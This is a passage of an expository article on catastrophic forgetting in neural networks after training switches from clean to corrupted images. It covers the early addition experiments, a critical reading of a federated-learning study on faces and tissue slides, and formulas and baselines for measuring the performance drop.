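# Catastrophic forgetting after a sudden change in training data: how the performance drop arises and how it is measured

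## What a sudden change of training data is, and what forgetting means

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier data after a neural network trains further on different data. It can happen even when the task stays the same. Suppose a network has learned to name the objects in ordinary photographs, and its training then continues on photographs of the same kinds of objects with noise, blur or dirt on them. The labels don't change, so a blurred dog is still labeled a dog. The network usually gets better at the altered photographs and worse at the ordinary ones. The ordinary photographs are the clean data, the altered ones are the corrupted data, and the moment when training changes from clean to corrupted data is the switch.

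Training data can change suddenly without anyone planning it. If a hospital keeps updating a model on its own scans and the MRI scanner develops a fault, the model starts training on faulty scans. Babendererde, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) simulated such changes in *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning*. They list ghost images from a malfunctioning scanner, defective or dirty cameras on cars, and changing weather among the causes of shifted data. A similar change happens to a language model when its developer runs out of carefully edited text and continues training on a lower-quality source.

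It is also common to update a working model on new data as they arrive. For data that change slowly, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, recommends training the existing network for a few more steps on the new data instead of starting from scratch. One of its examples is a traffic camera whose lens gradually wears. This is a reasonable way to keep up with the new images, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will still perform well on the old ones.

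### What a gradient step does

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each category of object. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare to knobs in their review *Deep learning*. A typical network at that time had up to hundreds of millions of weights.

Training turns the knobs. The training program feeds the network a few labelled images and measures how far its scores lie from the desired ones; this measure is the error, or loss. For each weight, the program then works out how much the error would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount. The full list of these amounts is the gradient. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

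w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the average error on the current handful of images (the batch), ∇L for the gradient of that error, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. The program repeats the step with each new batch, often many thousands of times, until the average error stops falling. LeCun and colleagues picture training as moving downhill through a hilly landscape, where each location is one setting of all the weights and the height is the error there.

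In the formula, L covers only the images in the current batch. After the switch, every batch consists of corrupted images, so no clean image contributes to the error or the gradient. If a step improves the answers on blurred dogs but worsens them on sharp dogs, the calculation doesn't include the damage. The network also keeps no separate store of the images it saw earlier. All that remains of them is their effect on the weights, which the next step changes.

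Training leaves a weight unchanged if it has no effect on the current error, because its gradient is zero (unless the training recipe also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, as many do). But the same weights serve many inputs at once. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research, traces forgetting to this sharing, and points out that it also lets a network generalise to new inputs and cope with degraded ones. On his account, learning the first data brings the network to one point in the space of possible weights, and learning the second data moves it to another. Forgetting is catastrophic when the new point is useless for the first data. In some parts of the space, even a small move is enough to wreck earlier learning.

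### Covariate shift and corruption

Statisticians call a model's inputs covariates, so a change in the inputs alone is called covariate shift. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs p(x) while p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons of them. In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, as when a disease becomes more common. In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, as with the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

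Corruption is a narrow and convenient kind of input change. The experimenter applies a function that adds noise or blur to an image and keeps the label. Amos Storkey's term "domain shift", from the opening chapter of the *Dataset Shift* book, fits this even better. He imagines an instrument that records an underlying scene, and the model receives only the recording. In domain shift, the instrument changes. For example, two cameras with different calibration will record the same scene as different pixel values.

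The difference between the two terms matters when corruption is strong. Under strict covariate shift, p(y|x) is fixed, so one ideal classifier works for both kinds of data. When the instrument changes, the relation between the recorded pixels and the label can change too. A mildly blurred dog is still recognisable, but with enough noise the picture could equally show a wolf, and only the experimenter knows that the label is still "dog". For mild corruption, the looser and more common term, covariate shift, is accurate enough.

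A model can forget even when p(y|x) stays fixed. Storkey gives the example of fitting a straight line to points that lie along a curve. A line fitted to the points in one region follows them closely but misses most of the rest, even though the curve hasn't changed, because no straight line fits the whole curve. A large image network is far more flexible than a line, so limited flexibility is a weaker explanation for its forgetting.

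Much of the work on corrupted images uses the corruptions from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption at five severity levels each, 75 corruptions in all, to the test photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 categories. They named the resulting dataset ImageNet-C and also made versions with smaller images.

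| Group | Corruption types and their everyday causes |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (light arrives in discrete units); impulse noise (bit errors that leave stray coloured dots) |
| Blur | defocus (lens out of focus); frosted glass (a window or panel in the way); motion (fast-moving camera); zoom (camera rushing toward the object) |
| Weather | snow; frost (ice crystals on the lens); fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
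| Digital | contrast (lighting and the object's colour); elastic distortion (small regions stretch or shrink); pixelation (enlarging a low-resolution image); JPEG (lossy compression) |

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severity as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". Within a level, they varied the corruption where they could, so each foggy image has its own cloud of fog. The corruption types are also slightly mixed, because the files are lightly compressed JPEGs and an image with Gaussian noise therefore has a little compression damage too.

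Each type of corruption has its own severity scale, so the same severity level does not mean the same amount of damage across types. For example, fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich corrected for this by dividing each network's errors on a corruption by the errors of AlexNet, an older image network, on the same corruption.

### Lack of robustness and forgetting

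ImageNet-C measures robustness rather than forgetting. It tests a network that has trained without these corruptions, keeps its weights fixed, and counts its mistakes on the corrupted images. ResNet-50, a widely used image network of the period, made far fewer mistakes on clean photographs than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but the extra errors that corruption caused were, on average, about 5% greater for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. ResNet-50 had not forgotten anything, because its weights were the same in both tests.

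Forgetting occurs only if the network's weights change. It is measured by testing the network on clean images before and after it trains on corrupted data.

| | Tested on clean images | Tested on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | the accuracy the network starts from | lower, if the network lacks robustness |
| After training on corrupted images | lower, if the network has forgotten | usually higher than before the switch |

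A robustness test compares the two cells of the top row, while a forgetting test compares the two cells of the left column. The two tests can even give opposite results. For example, a few hours of training on foggy images may fix a network's poor performance in fog but make it less accurate in clear weather.

People confuse the two failures partly because a remedy for one can cause the other. Training on blurred images can help a network that cannot handle blur, but if the clean images are then left out of training, forgetting can begin. Hendrycks and Dietterich tell researchers not to train on their corruptions for a different reason, which is that a network fitted to the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. They cite Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016), who trained networks further on one type of blur and found that the benefit did not carry over to other types. Researchers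 who study forgetting do train on corrupted images. Babendererde and colleagues, for instance, apply the same 15 corruptions to their training photographs. The objection does not apply to their work because they measure the change in accuracy on clean images and do not claim that their networks have become robust.

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn from data arriving in sequence. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) divides the field by what changes over time. In task-incremental learning, the network learns distinct tasks and is always told which one it is doing. In class-incremental learning, new categories keep arriving, and the network must tell all of them apart. In domain-incremental learning, which includes training on corrupted images, the problem and the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change. Another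 example is a system that learns to drive in one kind of weather and then in another.

When tasks are distinct and labelled, a developer can prevent forgetting altogether by keeping a separate network for each task. In the domain-incremental case, images come without labels at test time to show whether they are clean or corrupted. Separate networks would work only if something first identified the image type, so van de Ven and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent forgetting in this case.

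Their notation also defines "sudden" precisely. At each point in training, an example comes from either the clean distribution or the corrupted one, each with some probability. In a sudden switch, the clean probability falls from 1 to 0 between one update and the next. In a gradual change, such as the slow wear of a camera lens, it falls over many updates, perhaps with several intermediate degrees of damage along the way.

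### The addition experiments of 1989

Researchers first took notice of catastrophic forgetting in small networks that did sums. French credits this to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen and a 1990 paper by Ratcliff. Before then, researchers knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but they tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

McCloskey and Cohen were interested in human memory. In a 1959 study, Barnes and Underwood had asked people to memorise pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn a new adjective for each syllable. Their subjects forgot the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within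 one to five rounds of training on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. A second experiment, closer to Barnes and Underwood's, had the same result.

In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) tested networks on lists of items studied one after another, as psychologists test people. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from unfamiliar ones did not improve steadily with learning, and sometimes declined.

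These early cases differ from corruption in one way that looks decisive, which is that the second round of training required new answers. The network had learned to answer 6 to 1 + 5, and now had to answer 7 to 2 + 5. The clash is sharper with the syllables, because the same cue calls for a different word. The correct output for a blurred image of a dog is the one the network already gives for a sharp image, so it seems the network could keep its old answers and only add some tolerance for blur.

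The contrast is weaker on inspection. The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belonged to both of McCloskey and Cohen's sets, with the same answer each time, yet performance on even these fell sharply in the first rounds of the new training. Ruiz-Garcia (2022), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, goes further and argues that addition is a single task, which the 1989 network was being trained to memorise piecemeal. He built a network with 16 adjustable parameters that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, carrying as it goes. He trained it for 2,000 steps on the ones and then 2,000 on the twos, and its error on both sets kept falling throughout. The training data left two of the 16 parameters almost unchanged, because no sum in either set requires adding 1 and 1 with another 1 carried over.

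That network's design builds in much of the method of addition, so its success is weak evidence of how a general-purpose image network will behave. But it does show that a single rule can handle both the ones and the twos, so the 1989 network lost its old answers even though the new ones didn't contradict them. Similarly, the labels of clean and mildly corrupted photographs agree, so any forgetting between them has to come from the way training changes the weights.

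## The experiment: train on clean images, switch to corrupted ones, test on clean ones

Babendererde and colleagues measured forgetting after a switch to images corrupted at a range of strengths, using photographs of celebrities' faces and microscope slides of prostate tissue. At the strongest corruption, the face network lost 1.24% of its accuracy on clean images, while the tissue network lost 18.89% of its score on clean images.

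### Federated averaging

Both networks learned by federated learning, in which many devices or institutions, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. It suits hospitals, because privacy rules such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe limit what they can pool. Babendererde and colleagues used the most common method, federated averaging. In each round, a server sends the current weights to some of the clients, each client trains them further on its own data, and the server averages the results:

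w_new = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n) / n

Here w_1 to w_n are the weights that the n clients send back. In the forgetting experiment, all clients switch to corrupted images in the same round, so it is much like switching the training data on a single computer. The federated set-up matters mostly because it determines how much training happens in one round, which was probably very little for the faces.

### The protocol

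The experiment has six steps:

1. Train the network on clean images for a fixed number of rounds, enough for its performance to level off.
2. Test it on clean images and record the result, p_before.
3. Corrupt the training images of every client at one strength, α.
4. Train the same network on these images for another fixed number of rounds.
5. Test it on clean images again, and subtract the new result, p_after, from p_before.
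6. Repeat the whole procedure for the next value of α.

The published percentages give the difference as a share of p_before, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 81% would count as a drop of 10%.

| | Faces (CelebA) | Prostate tissue (PESO) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | decide whether the person is smiling | mark the epithelium, the tissue that lines the glands |
| Images | 202,599 photographs in the full collection | 102 slides, from which clients sample patches of 114 × 114 pixels |
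| Network | vision transformer | U-Net |
| Clients | 227, with 10 training in each round | 10, with 4 training in each round |
| Clean training | 200 rounds | 500 rounds |
| Corrupted training | 100 rounds | 40 rounds |
| Runs with different random seeds | 10 | 3 |
| Measure | accuracy | Dice score |

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. A U-Net condenses an image into coarse features and then expands them into a label for each pixel. The Dice score is twice the area of overlap between the predicted region and the true one, divided by the sum of their areas, so it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

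For the faces, Babendererde and colleagues used Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions, with the strength α set to one of five severity levels. The tissue slides needed different corruptions, so the researchers brightened them or overlaid pictures of thread, dark dirt, blood cells or stray skin-like cells. For the overlays, α set how much of the image they covered.

Babendererde and colleagues describe in their supplement how they also calibrated the tissue corruptions. They first adjusted each corruption until the Dice score of a network trained on clean slides fell from 94% to 75% on the corrupted slides. Next, they trained a network on corrupted slides from the start and checked that its score on clean slides was at least 5% lower. Finally, they looked for forgetting. A network trained only on clean slides should score higher on clean slides than on corrupted ones, and further training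 on corrupted slides should reverse that order.

Every tissue corruption in the experiment had passed these tests, so it was no surprise that the tissue network forgot. The main experiment could still show how much it forgot and how forgetting increased with the strength of the corruption. The face corruptions were ready-made and had not been selected this way.

### The size of the drop

On the faces, accuracy on clean images fell in the first rounds after the switch and stayed lower for the rest of the 100 rounds. The final drop grew with each increase in corruption strength, up to 1.24%. The tissue network's drop also grew with strength, up to 18.89%. If the tissue runs started near the calibration's Dice score of 94%, they ended at about 76% on clean slides, almost the same as the clean-trained network's score on corrupted slides.

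For both datasets, the drop grew fastest in the last third of the strength scale. For the faces, this observation rests on only two levels, 4 and 5. It also depends on how Hendrycks and Dietterich spaced their levels, since a different spacing of the same corruptions could make the curve look straighter or more curved.

Babendererde and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap between the two datasets. The networks may differ in robustness, and a classifier can use the undamaged parts of a face, while a segmentation network has to label the damaged regions too. They also point out that CelebA's photographs come from many cameras under varied lighting, so the network had already been trained on something like the milder corruptions, whereas the tissue slides come from a scanner under more controlled conditions.

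The second explanation fits poorly because it accounts for mistakes on corrupted images, while the experiment measures mistakes on clean ones, where nothing covers the tissue. Damaged regions could still matter indirectly, by causing the network to learn the wrong patterns during training, but that is a different argument that needs separate evidence. The explanation based on natural variety is better because it implies that the switch was a smaller change for the face network.

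To explain the difference in robustness, they cite *Rethinking Architecture Design for Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* by Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), whose code they also used for the faces. Qu and colleagues divided a set of small photographs so that each client held only two of its ten categories, then trained one network on the clients in turn. When a ResNet moved from the third client to the fourth, its accuracy on the third client's categories fell from over 98% to under 1%, while a vision transformer's accuracy stayed at 98%. This test involved new categories rather than corruption. A U-Net, like a ResNet, is a convolutional network, which builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, so the choice of network could explain much of the gap between faces and tissue. Testing this would require training both kinds of network on the same images.

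Pretraining could matter as well. All of Qu and colleagues' main models started federated training from ImageNet weights. In a separate test on the same two-category clients, they trained another type of transformer, this time with federated averaging. It reached 96.4% accuracy when it started from pretrained weights and 64.5% when it started from scratch. If the face network of Babendererde and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights, it had an advantage unrelated to faces or smiles.

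### How much training the face network received

The number of rounds is a poor measure of the amount of training. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs, but Qu and colleagues divided only 1,213 of them among 227 clients, because they left out every client with more than eight photographs. Babendererde and colleagues used the same code and number of clients, so they probably used the same selection.

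In that case, the training after the switch was very short. Each client had at most eight photographs and the batch size was 32, so one pass over a client's data was a single gradient step. Each round averaged ten such steps, based on about 53 photographs. The 100 rounds amounted to about 100 averaged steps, and a typical client took part in four or five of them. The tissue network had only 40 rounds, but each client could draw many patches from its slides, so one round probably contained far more steps.

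The weight updates may also have been small. The supplement lists a "step size" of 30 for the faces, next to a learning rate of 0.02. Qu and colleagues trained some of their convolutional networks with a schedule that halves the learning rate every 30 rounds. If the entry refers to this schedule, and the schedule did not restart at the switch, the learning rate had fallen to 1/64 of its original value by round 200, after six halvings. The weights could then have changed very little. This would help explain why the face network forgot so little, but not why the tissue network forgot more, because the entry for tissue (100, over 500 rounds) implies a similar reduction.

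For these reasons, the 1.24% figure is weak evidence that training on corrupted images does little harm to a face classifier. A longer run or larger steps might have done more damage.

### Results by type of corruption

The main face experiment used all 15 corruptions. To compare them, Babendererde and colleagues also tested each one alone at full strength, with only 50 rounds of training after the switch. Contrast changes reduced accuracy on clean faces the most, and noise also had a large effect. Their explanation is that a change in contrast can make the mouth harder to see, and that noise breaks up its outline.

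This again explains why the training images were hard to read, but the mouths in the test images were visible, so the explanation is missing a step. A network that can't see the mouth may learn to rely on other signs of a smile and then rely on them in clean images too, though the experiment did not test this. The ranking is also not general, since a task that depended on hair colour or head shape could easily produce a different order.

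### Whether 1.24% is catastrophic

Qu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.63% on the same task, using a vision transformer and federated averaging. From that level, a relative drop of 1.24% is about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly one extra mistake in every 93 photographs. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so it is fairer to compare the drop with the network's 36.6-point lead over guessing, but it is still only about 3% of that lead.

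The drop is also small compared with the usual variation in such results. Qu and colleagues report a spread of 7.12 points around their 86.63%. Babendererde and colleagues reduced the effect of this variation by running ten seeds and, according to their pseudocode, comparing each run with a baseline from the same seed. Even a small drop can be real under these conditions, and the fact that it grew steadily as the corruption got stronger suggests that it was.

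Other experiments have produced much larger losses. The 1989 addition network went from perfect to useless, as did the ResNet of Qu and colleagues on one client's categories. In *Federated Learning Under Temporal Drift* (2026), a federated network learned to recognise clothing while the available categories changed with the seasons, such as from coats and boots to T-shirts and sandals. Its accuracy rose to about 74%, then fell to roughly 28% when the season changed. These networks were trained on new categories or new answers, so their losses are not a fair guide to the effect of corrupted images, but they show what "catastrophic" usually refers to.

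By that standard, 1.24% is not catastrophic, because the face network remained almost as useful as before. The tissue result is a more serious loss, particularly for a medical tool, but a network with a Dice score of about 76% is still far from useless. Babendererde and colleagues follow the common practice of using "catastrophic forgetting" as the name of the process, even when the drop in performance is small.

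Their baseline also leaves some doubt about the exact size of the performance drop. They compare the network with itself just before the switch, not with an unshifted control, which is an identical network that continues training on clean images for the same number of extra rounds. If 100 more clean rounds would have improved the face network by another point, the drop caused by the corruption was nearly twice the published figure.

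### Client drift

Babendererde and colleagues measured forgetting to show that it is related to client drift, a problem in federated learning in which differences between clients make the shared model worse. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens. Each client's training pulls the weights toward the values that best suit its own data. The server averages the clients' weights, so the shared model moves toward the average of these separate optima. That average is generally not the best setting for all the data together, and the mismatch makes training slower and less stable.

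Babendererde and colleagues produced client drift by corrupting the images of some clients from the start of training. They ran 11 scenarios, raising the share of clients with corrupted images from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and tested each final network on clean images. Performance fell as the share rose, and fell faster once it reached at least two thirds.

| Largest relative drop on clean test images | Faces | Prostate tissue |
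|---|---|---|
| Clean training first, then corrupted images for all clients | 1.24% | 18.89% |
| Corrupted images for all clients from the start | 3.44% | 11.89% |

The largest drops in this experiment came when every client had corrupted images, and it is doubtful that client drift caused them. Karimireddy and colleagues attribute client drift to differences between clients. When all clients have corrupted images, they may still differ in which corruptions they have, but they are no longer split into a clean group and a corrupted group. The damage kept growing as the share of clients with corrupted images rose to 100%, whereas it should have peaked somewhere in the middle if disagreement between the two groups were the main cause. A simpler reading is that the experiment mostly measures what happens as a network sees fewer clean images.

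In a later paper, *Federated-Continual Dynamic Segmentation of Histopathology guided by Barlow Continuity*, Babendererde, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use "client drift" more broadly, for any case where the central model degrades because it combines clients that trained on shifted data. The 100% scenario fits this definition, but the term then covers two different causes, either of which could produce a drop.

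In the table, a face network that had never seen a clean image lost 3.44%, while one trained on clean images first lost 1.24%. Much of the benefit of the early clean training therefore survived the switch. In the tissue experiment, however, the network first trained on clean slides for 500 rounds ended up worse on clean slides than one that had never seen any.

If both figures come from the same strength of corruption, as the pseudocode indicates, forgetting alone cannot explain this. A network that forgot everything it had learned from clean slides, and then learned fully from the corrupted ones, should perform as well as a network trained only on corrupted slides. Perhaps 40 rounds were too few for the tissue network to settle after the switch, and it was tested while its performance was temporarily low. With only three seeds, chance could also have contributed.

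### What the correlation can support

To link the two problems, Babendererde and colleagues compared two curves. One shows the performance drop against the share of corrupted clients, and the other shows the drop after the switch against corruption strength. They matched the scales so that 50% of clients corresponds to half the maximum strength, and calculated how closely the drops agree.

| | Faces | Prostate tissue |
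|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (do the curves rank the points in the same order?) | 1.0 | 0.9909 |
| Pearson correlation (do the drops lie on a straight line when plotted against each other?) | 0.9712 | 0.9385 |

They conclude that the numbers clearly support their hypothesis that the two drops are correlated, and that the two problems are related. The first conclusion is correct but uninformative, because both curves rise, and any two curves that rise at every step have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1, whatever their causes. The tissue correlation of 0.9909 is what 11 points give when a single pair of neighbours is out of order.

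Rising curves usually have a high Pearson correlation too, although this measure looks more demanding. For example, the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with their squares, even though the numbers form a straight line and the squares form a curve that starts flat and ends steep. Unrelated quantities that both rise, such as a growing child's height and the price of bread over the same years, could give a similar result.

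The face data also include only six measurements, one at zero and one at each of the five severity levels. The comparison needs 11 points, so Babendererde and colleagues filled in the other five by drawing straight lines between the measurements. A point halfway along a rising line always fits the trend, so the five added points could not have counted against the hypothesis.

A stronger test would look for cases where the two problems behave differently, by checking whether the corruption types that cause the most forgetting also cause the most client drift, or whether a remedy for one always helps with the other. The supplement has some evidence of this kind. Contrast had the largest effect in both experiments, and replay, a standard remedy for forgetting, reduced both drops.

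A more direct argument for a connection doesn't depend on correlated curves. *Rethinking Client Drift in Federated Learning* (2023) treats each round of federated learning as a small case of continual learning. The client receives weights that reflect everyone's data and trains them only on its own. This moves the weights away from the shared solution and makes the model forget what it learned from the other clients' data. On this view, client drift is partly forgetting, repeated in every round. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a review of the combined field, likewise uses the term "spatial-temporal catastrophic forgetting" for changes across clients and over time.

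### The "generalization bump"

Babendererde and colleagues combined both kinds of shift on the faces. They first trained a network with some of the clients corrupted, then gave all clients images corrupted at a chosen strength, and tested the network on clean images. Strong shifts of either kind lowered accuracy, as expected. The most surprising result was that the network did better with moderate amounts of both shifts than with only one. They call this peak the "generalization bump".

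Babendererde and colleagues measured the bump in accuracy at its highest point. Combining the switch with corrupted clients in the first phase improved accuracy by 0.64% over the switch alone and by 1.40% over corrupted clients alone. These figures compare the combination with a single shift, not with ordinary training on clean images, so they only weakly support the researchers' suggestion that combining federated and continual learning could outperform conventional methods.

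The bump also appeared when Babendererde and colleagues added replay, which mixes old examples into later training. Each client trained on extra clean images that made up 20% of its data. The corresponding improvements were 0.80% and 1.60%, and the peak moved toward stronger corruption after the switch. They report that replay also halved the largest client-drift loss on the faces, from 3.45% to 1.69%, and cut the forgetting loss from 1.24% to 0.12%. They give the second reduction as 82.63%, but the two figures work out to about 90%. One of the numbers must be wrong; a remaining loss of 0.21% or 0.22% would fit the stated percentage.

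Babendererde and colleagues suggest two explanations for the bump. First, shifts across clients and over time may produce more varied weights, and averaging these may give a more general model, much as a group of different models often outperforms a single one. Second, the changing corruption may act like noise on the training data, which would also lead the clients to more varied weights. They acknowledge that there is no objective way to prove or test either idea definitively, but some tests seem feasible. They could measure how far apart the clients' weights are, or train a network on the same images in the same order without any clients. If the bump still appeared without clients, averaging could not be the cause.

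There are also more ordinary explanations. A network that saw corrupted images in the first phase has less to adjust to at the switch, so it should forget less than one trained only on clean images. This would account for the 0.64%. The 1.40% could have a similar cause. In the pseudocode, the corrupted clients in the first phase have images corrupted at full strength, while the corruption in the second phase can be much milder. For a network that began with many badly corrupted images, the switch to mild corruption may be a move toward cleaner data, which should improve accuracy on clean images.

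The runs may also differ in how long they trained. If the runs with client drift alone stopped after 200 rounds, as in the separate client-drift experiment, the combined runs had 100 more rounds, which could account for some of the improvement. The pseudocode removes this difference by giving every run the extra rounds, but a run with a switch strength of zero then spends them on clean images and is no longer a case of client drift alone.

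Chance may have made the bump look larger, too. With 11 shares of corrupted clients and six strengths (including zero), there are up to 66 combinations, and the highest result among them is likely to be partly luck. The bump appeared again with replay, which is evidence against pure chance, but that result came from the same dataset and the same kind of network. A repeat on the tissue slides, where the individual drops are many times larger than the bump, would be more convincing.

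## Baselines and formulas for the performance drop

Babendererde and colleagues compared each network's performance with its own performance just before the switch. Three other baselines are possible, and the choice of baseline can change both the size of the drop and its meaning.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | How to obtain it | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-switch network | Test the network just before the switch | How far its accuracy has moved since then, for whatever reason |
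| Unshifted control | Continue training a copy on clean images, with the same settings and number of steps | The effect of changing the data, apart from the effect of further training |
| Joint training | Train a network on clean and corrupted images mixed together | Whether one network of this kind can handle both |
| Corrupted data only | Train a network from scratch on corrupted images | How much of the clean performance corrupted images can teach by themselves |

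Using the pre-switch network as the baseline requires no extra training, and it suits practical decisions, such as whether a hospital should keep its old model or switch to the updated one. But this baseline mixes the effect of corruption with the effect of further training, which may have hidden part of the face network's drop. It can also exaggerate a drop. If the learning rate jumped back up at the switch, that jump, rather than the corruption, may have caused some of the damage. An unshifted control goes through the same jump on clean images, so comparing it with the shifted network removes the jump's effect.

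Joint training tests whether a network forgets because it is too small. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out that if a network can learn two tasks together but forgets one when it learns them in turn, lack of capacity is not the cause. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 20 different angles. With all the angles shuffled together, its average accuracy was 83% after one pass through the data and 89% after five. When the angles came one after another, its average accuracy was 53% with one pass per angle and 43% with five.

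Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after adding noise or blur to between 0% and 100% of the training images. Corrupting 10% of the images considerably improved performance on corrupted test images and had little effect on clean ones. Larger shares generally increased the loss on clean images, especially when the corruption was strong. But each corrupted image replaced a clean one, so a network trained on 75% corrupted images saw only a quarter of the clean images. A joint baseline is fairer if it keeps all the clean images and adds the corrupted ones.

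A network that trains only on corrupted images can still classify clean ones well. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), simple networks learned from handwritten digits so noisy that people could hardly recognise them, yet classified about 80% to 90% of clean digits correctly. A small drop in accuracy on clean digits therefore doesn't prove that the early learning survived, because a network could forget everything it had learned from clean digits, relearn the task from noisy ones, and still score over 80%.

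The corrupted-only network also needs enough training. If its training stops too early, its accuracy will be too low, and the switched network will seem to have kept more of its clean training than it has. The simplest remedy is to train both networks until their accuracy on clean images levels off.

### Formulas for a single switch

Let p_before and p_after be the accuracy on clean images before and after the switch, and let c be the accuracy of guessing. There are three common ways to express the drop:

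absolute drop = p_before − p_after

relative drop = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

share of the margin above chance = (p_before − p_after) / (p_before − c)

To measure the drop against an unshifted control, replace p_before with the control's accuracy, p_control, throughout.

The relative drop makes it easier to compare tasks with different starting levels. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) uses it for this purpose and reverses the subtraction for measures where a lower value is better, such as error. However, the relative drop is calculated from the full starting accuracy, including the part the network could get by guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a network that falls from 90% to the 50% expected from guessing has lost everything useful, but its relative drop is only 44%.

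The share of the margin above chance corrects for this, and it follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a network knows a fraction t of the answers and guesses the rest at random among k options. Its accuracy a is then

a = t + (1 − t)/k, which gives t = (ka − 1)/(k − 1)

The fall in t, the estimated share of questions answered correctly without guessing, divided by its starting value, equals the share of the margin above chance that is lost, with chance accuracy c set to 1/k. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, apply this correction for guessing to a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. Its accuracy of 87.7% on a yes-or-no benchmark becomes about 75.5% after the correction. On a four-option benchmark, the corrected score is only 32.3%.

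It is better to understand t as a rescaled accuracy than as a count of known answers, because a real network's answers are not all either known or randomly guessed. The value of c should account for unequal class sizes. If 80% of the test images show healthy tissue, a network can score 80% by always answering "healthy", so c should be 80% rather than 50%.

None of the formulas works well when the baseline is close to chance. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a floor effect, in which a system that never learned a task has almost nothing to forget, so its absolute drop is misleadingly small. The paper's remedy is to measure forgetting only on tasks that the system had learned to a set standard. With ratios, a small fluctuation near chance can look like a large change. In *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019), two networks appeared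 to improve on a set of house-number photographs, but their baseline was at chance and the researchers dismissed the result as noise.

All of these formulas give a net change. An 8-point drop could mean that the model lost correct answers on 8% of the questions and gained none, or that it lost 20% and gained 12%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), the source of Colasurdo and colleagues' guessing correction, also counts the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards, and those that changed from wrong to correct. Lucky guesses produce changes in both directions, so the method subtracts the number expected from guessing alone.

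### Scores from continual learning

Continual-learning researchers often train a network through many stages and need one score for the whole sequence. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the network on every task after each stage. If R_i,j is its accuracy on task j after stage i, and there are T stages, their measure of backward transfer is

BWT = [(R_T,1 − R_1,1) + (R_T,2 − R_2,2) + … + (R_T,T−1 − R_T−1,T−1)] / (T − 1)

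Each bracket subtracts the accuracy on an old task just after the network learned it from the final accuracy on that task. A negative result means forgetting. With one switch there are only two stages, and the formula reduces to p_after − p_before, the absolute drop with its sign reversed.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare the current accuracy with the best earlier one instead. If a_l is the accuracy on an old task after stage l, forgetting after stage k is

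f = max(a_1, …, a_k−1) − a_k

In one example, accuracy on the first task goes from 70% to 80%, 60% and finally 50% over four stages. Backward transfer gives a loss of 20 points, measured from the initial 70%, while the forgetting measure gives 30, measured from the 80% peak. The two measures agree when there is a single switch with one test beforehand. If a researcher tests many times before the switch and keeps the best result, the forgetting measure tends to come out too high, because the best of many noisy results usually overstates the true accuracy.

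Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, use a jointly trained network as the reference, which they call the offline model. Their score for the first dataset is

Ω_base = (α_2 + α_3 + … + α_T) / [(T − 1) × α_ideal]

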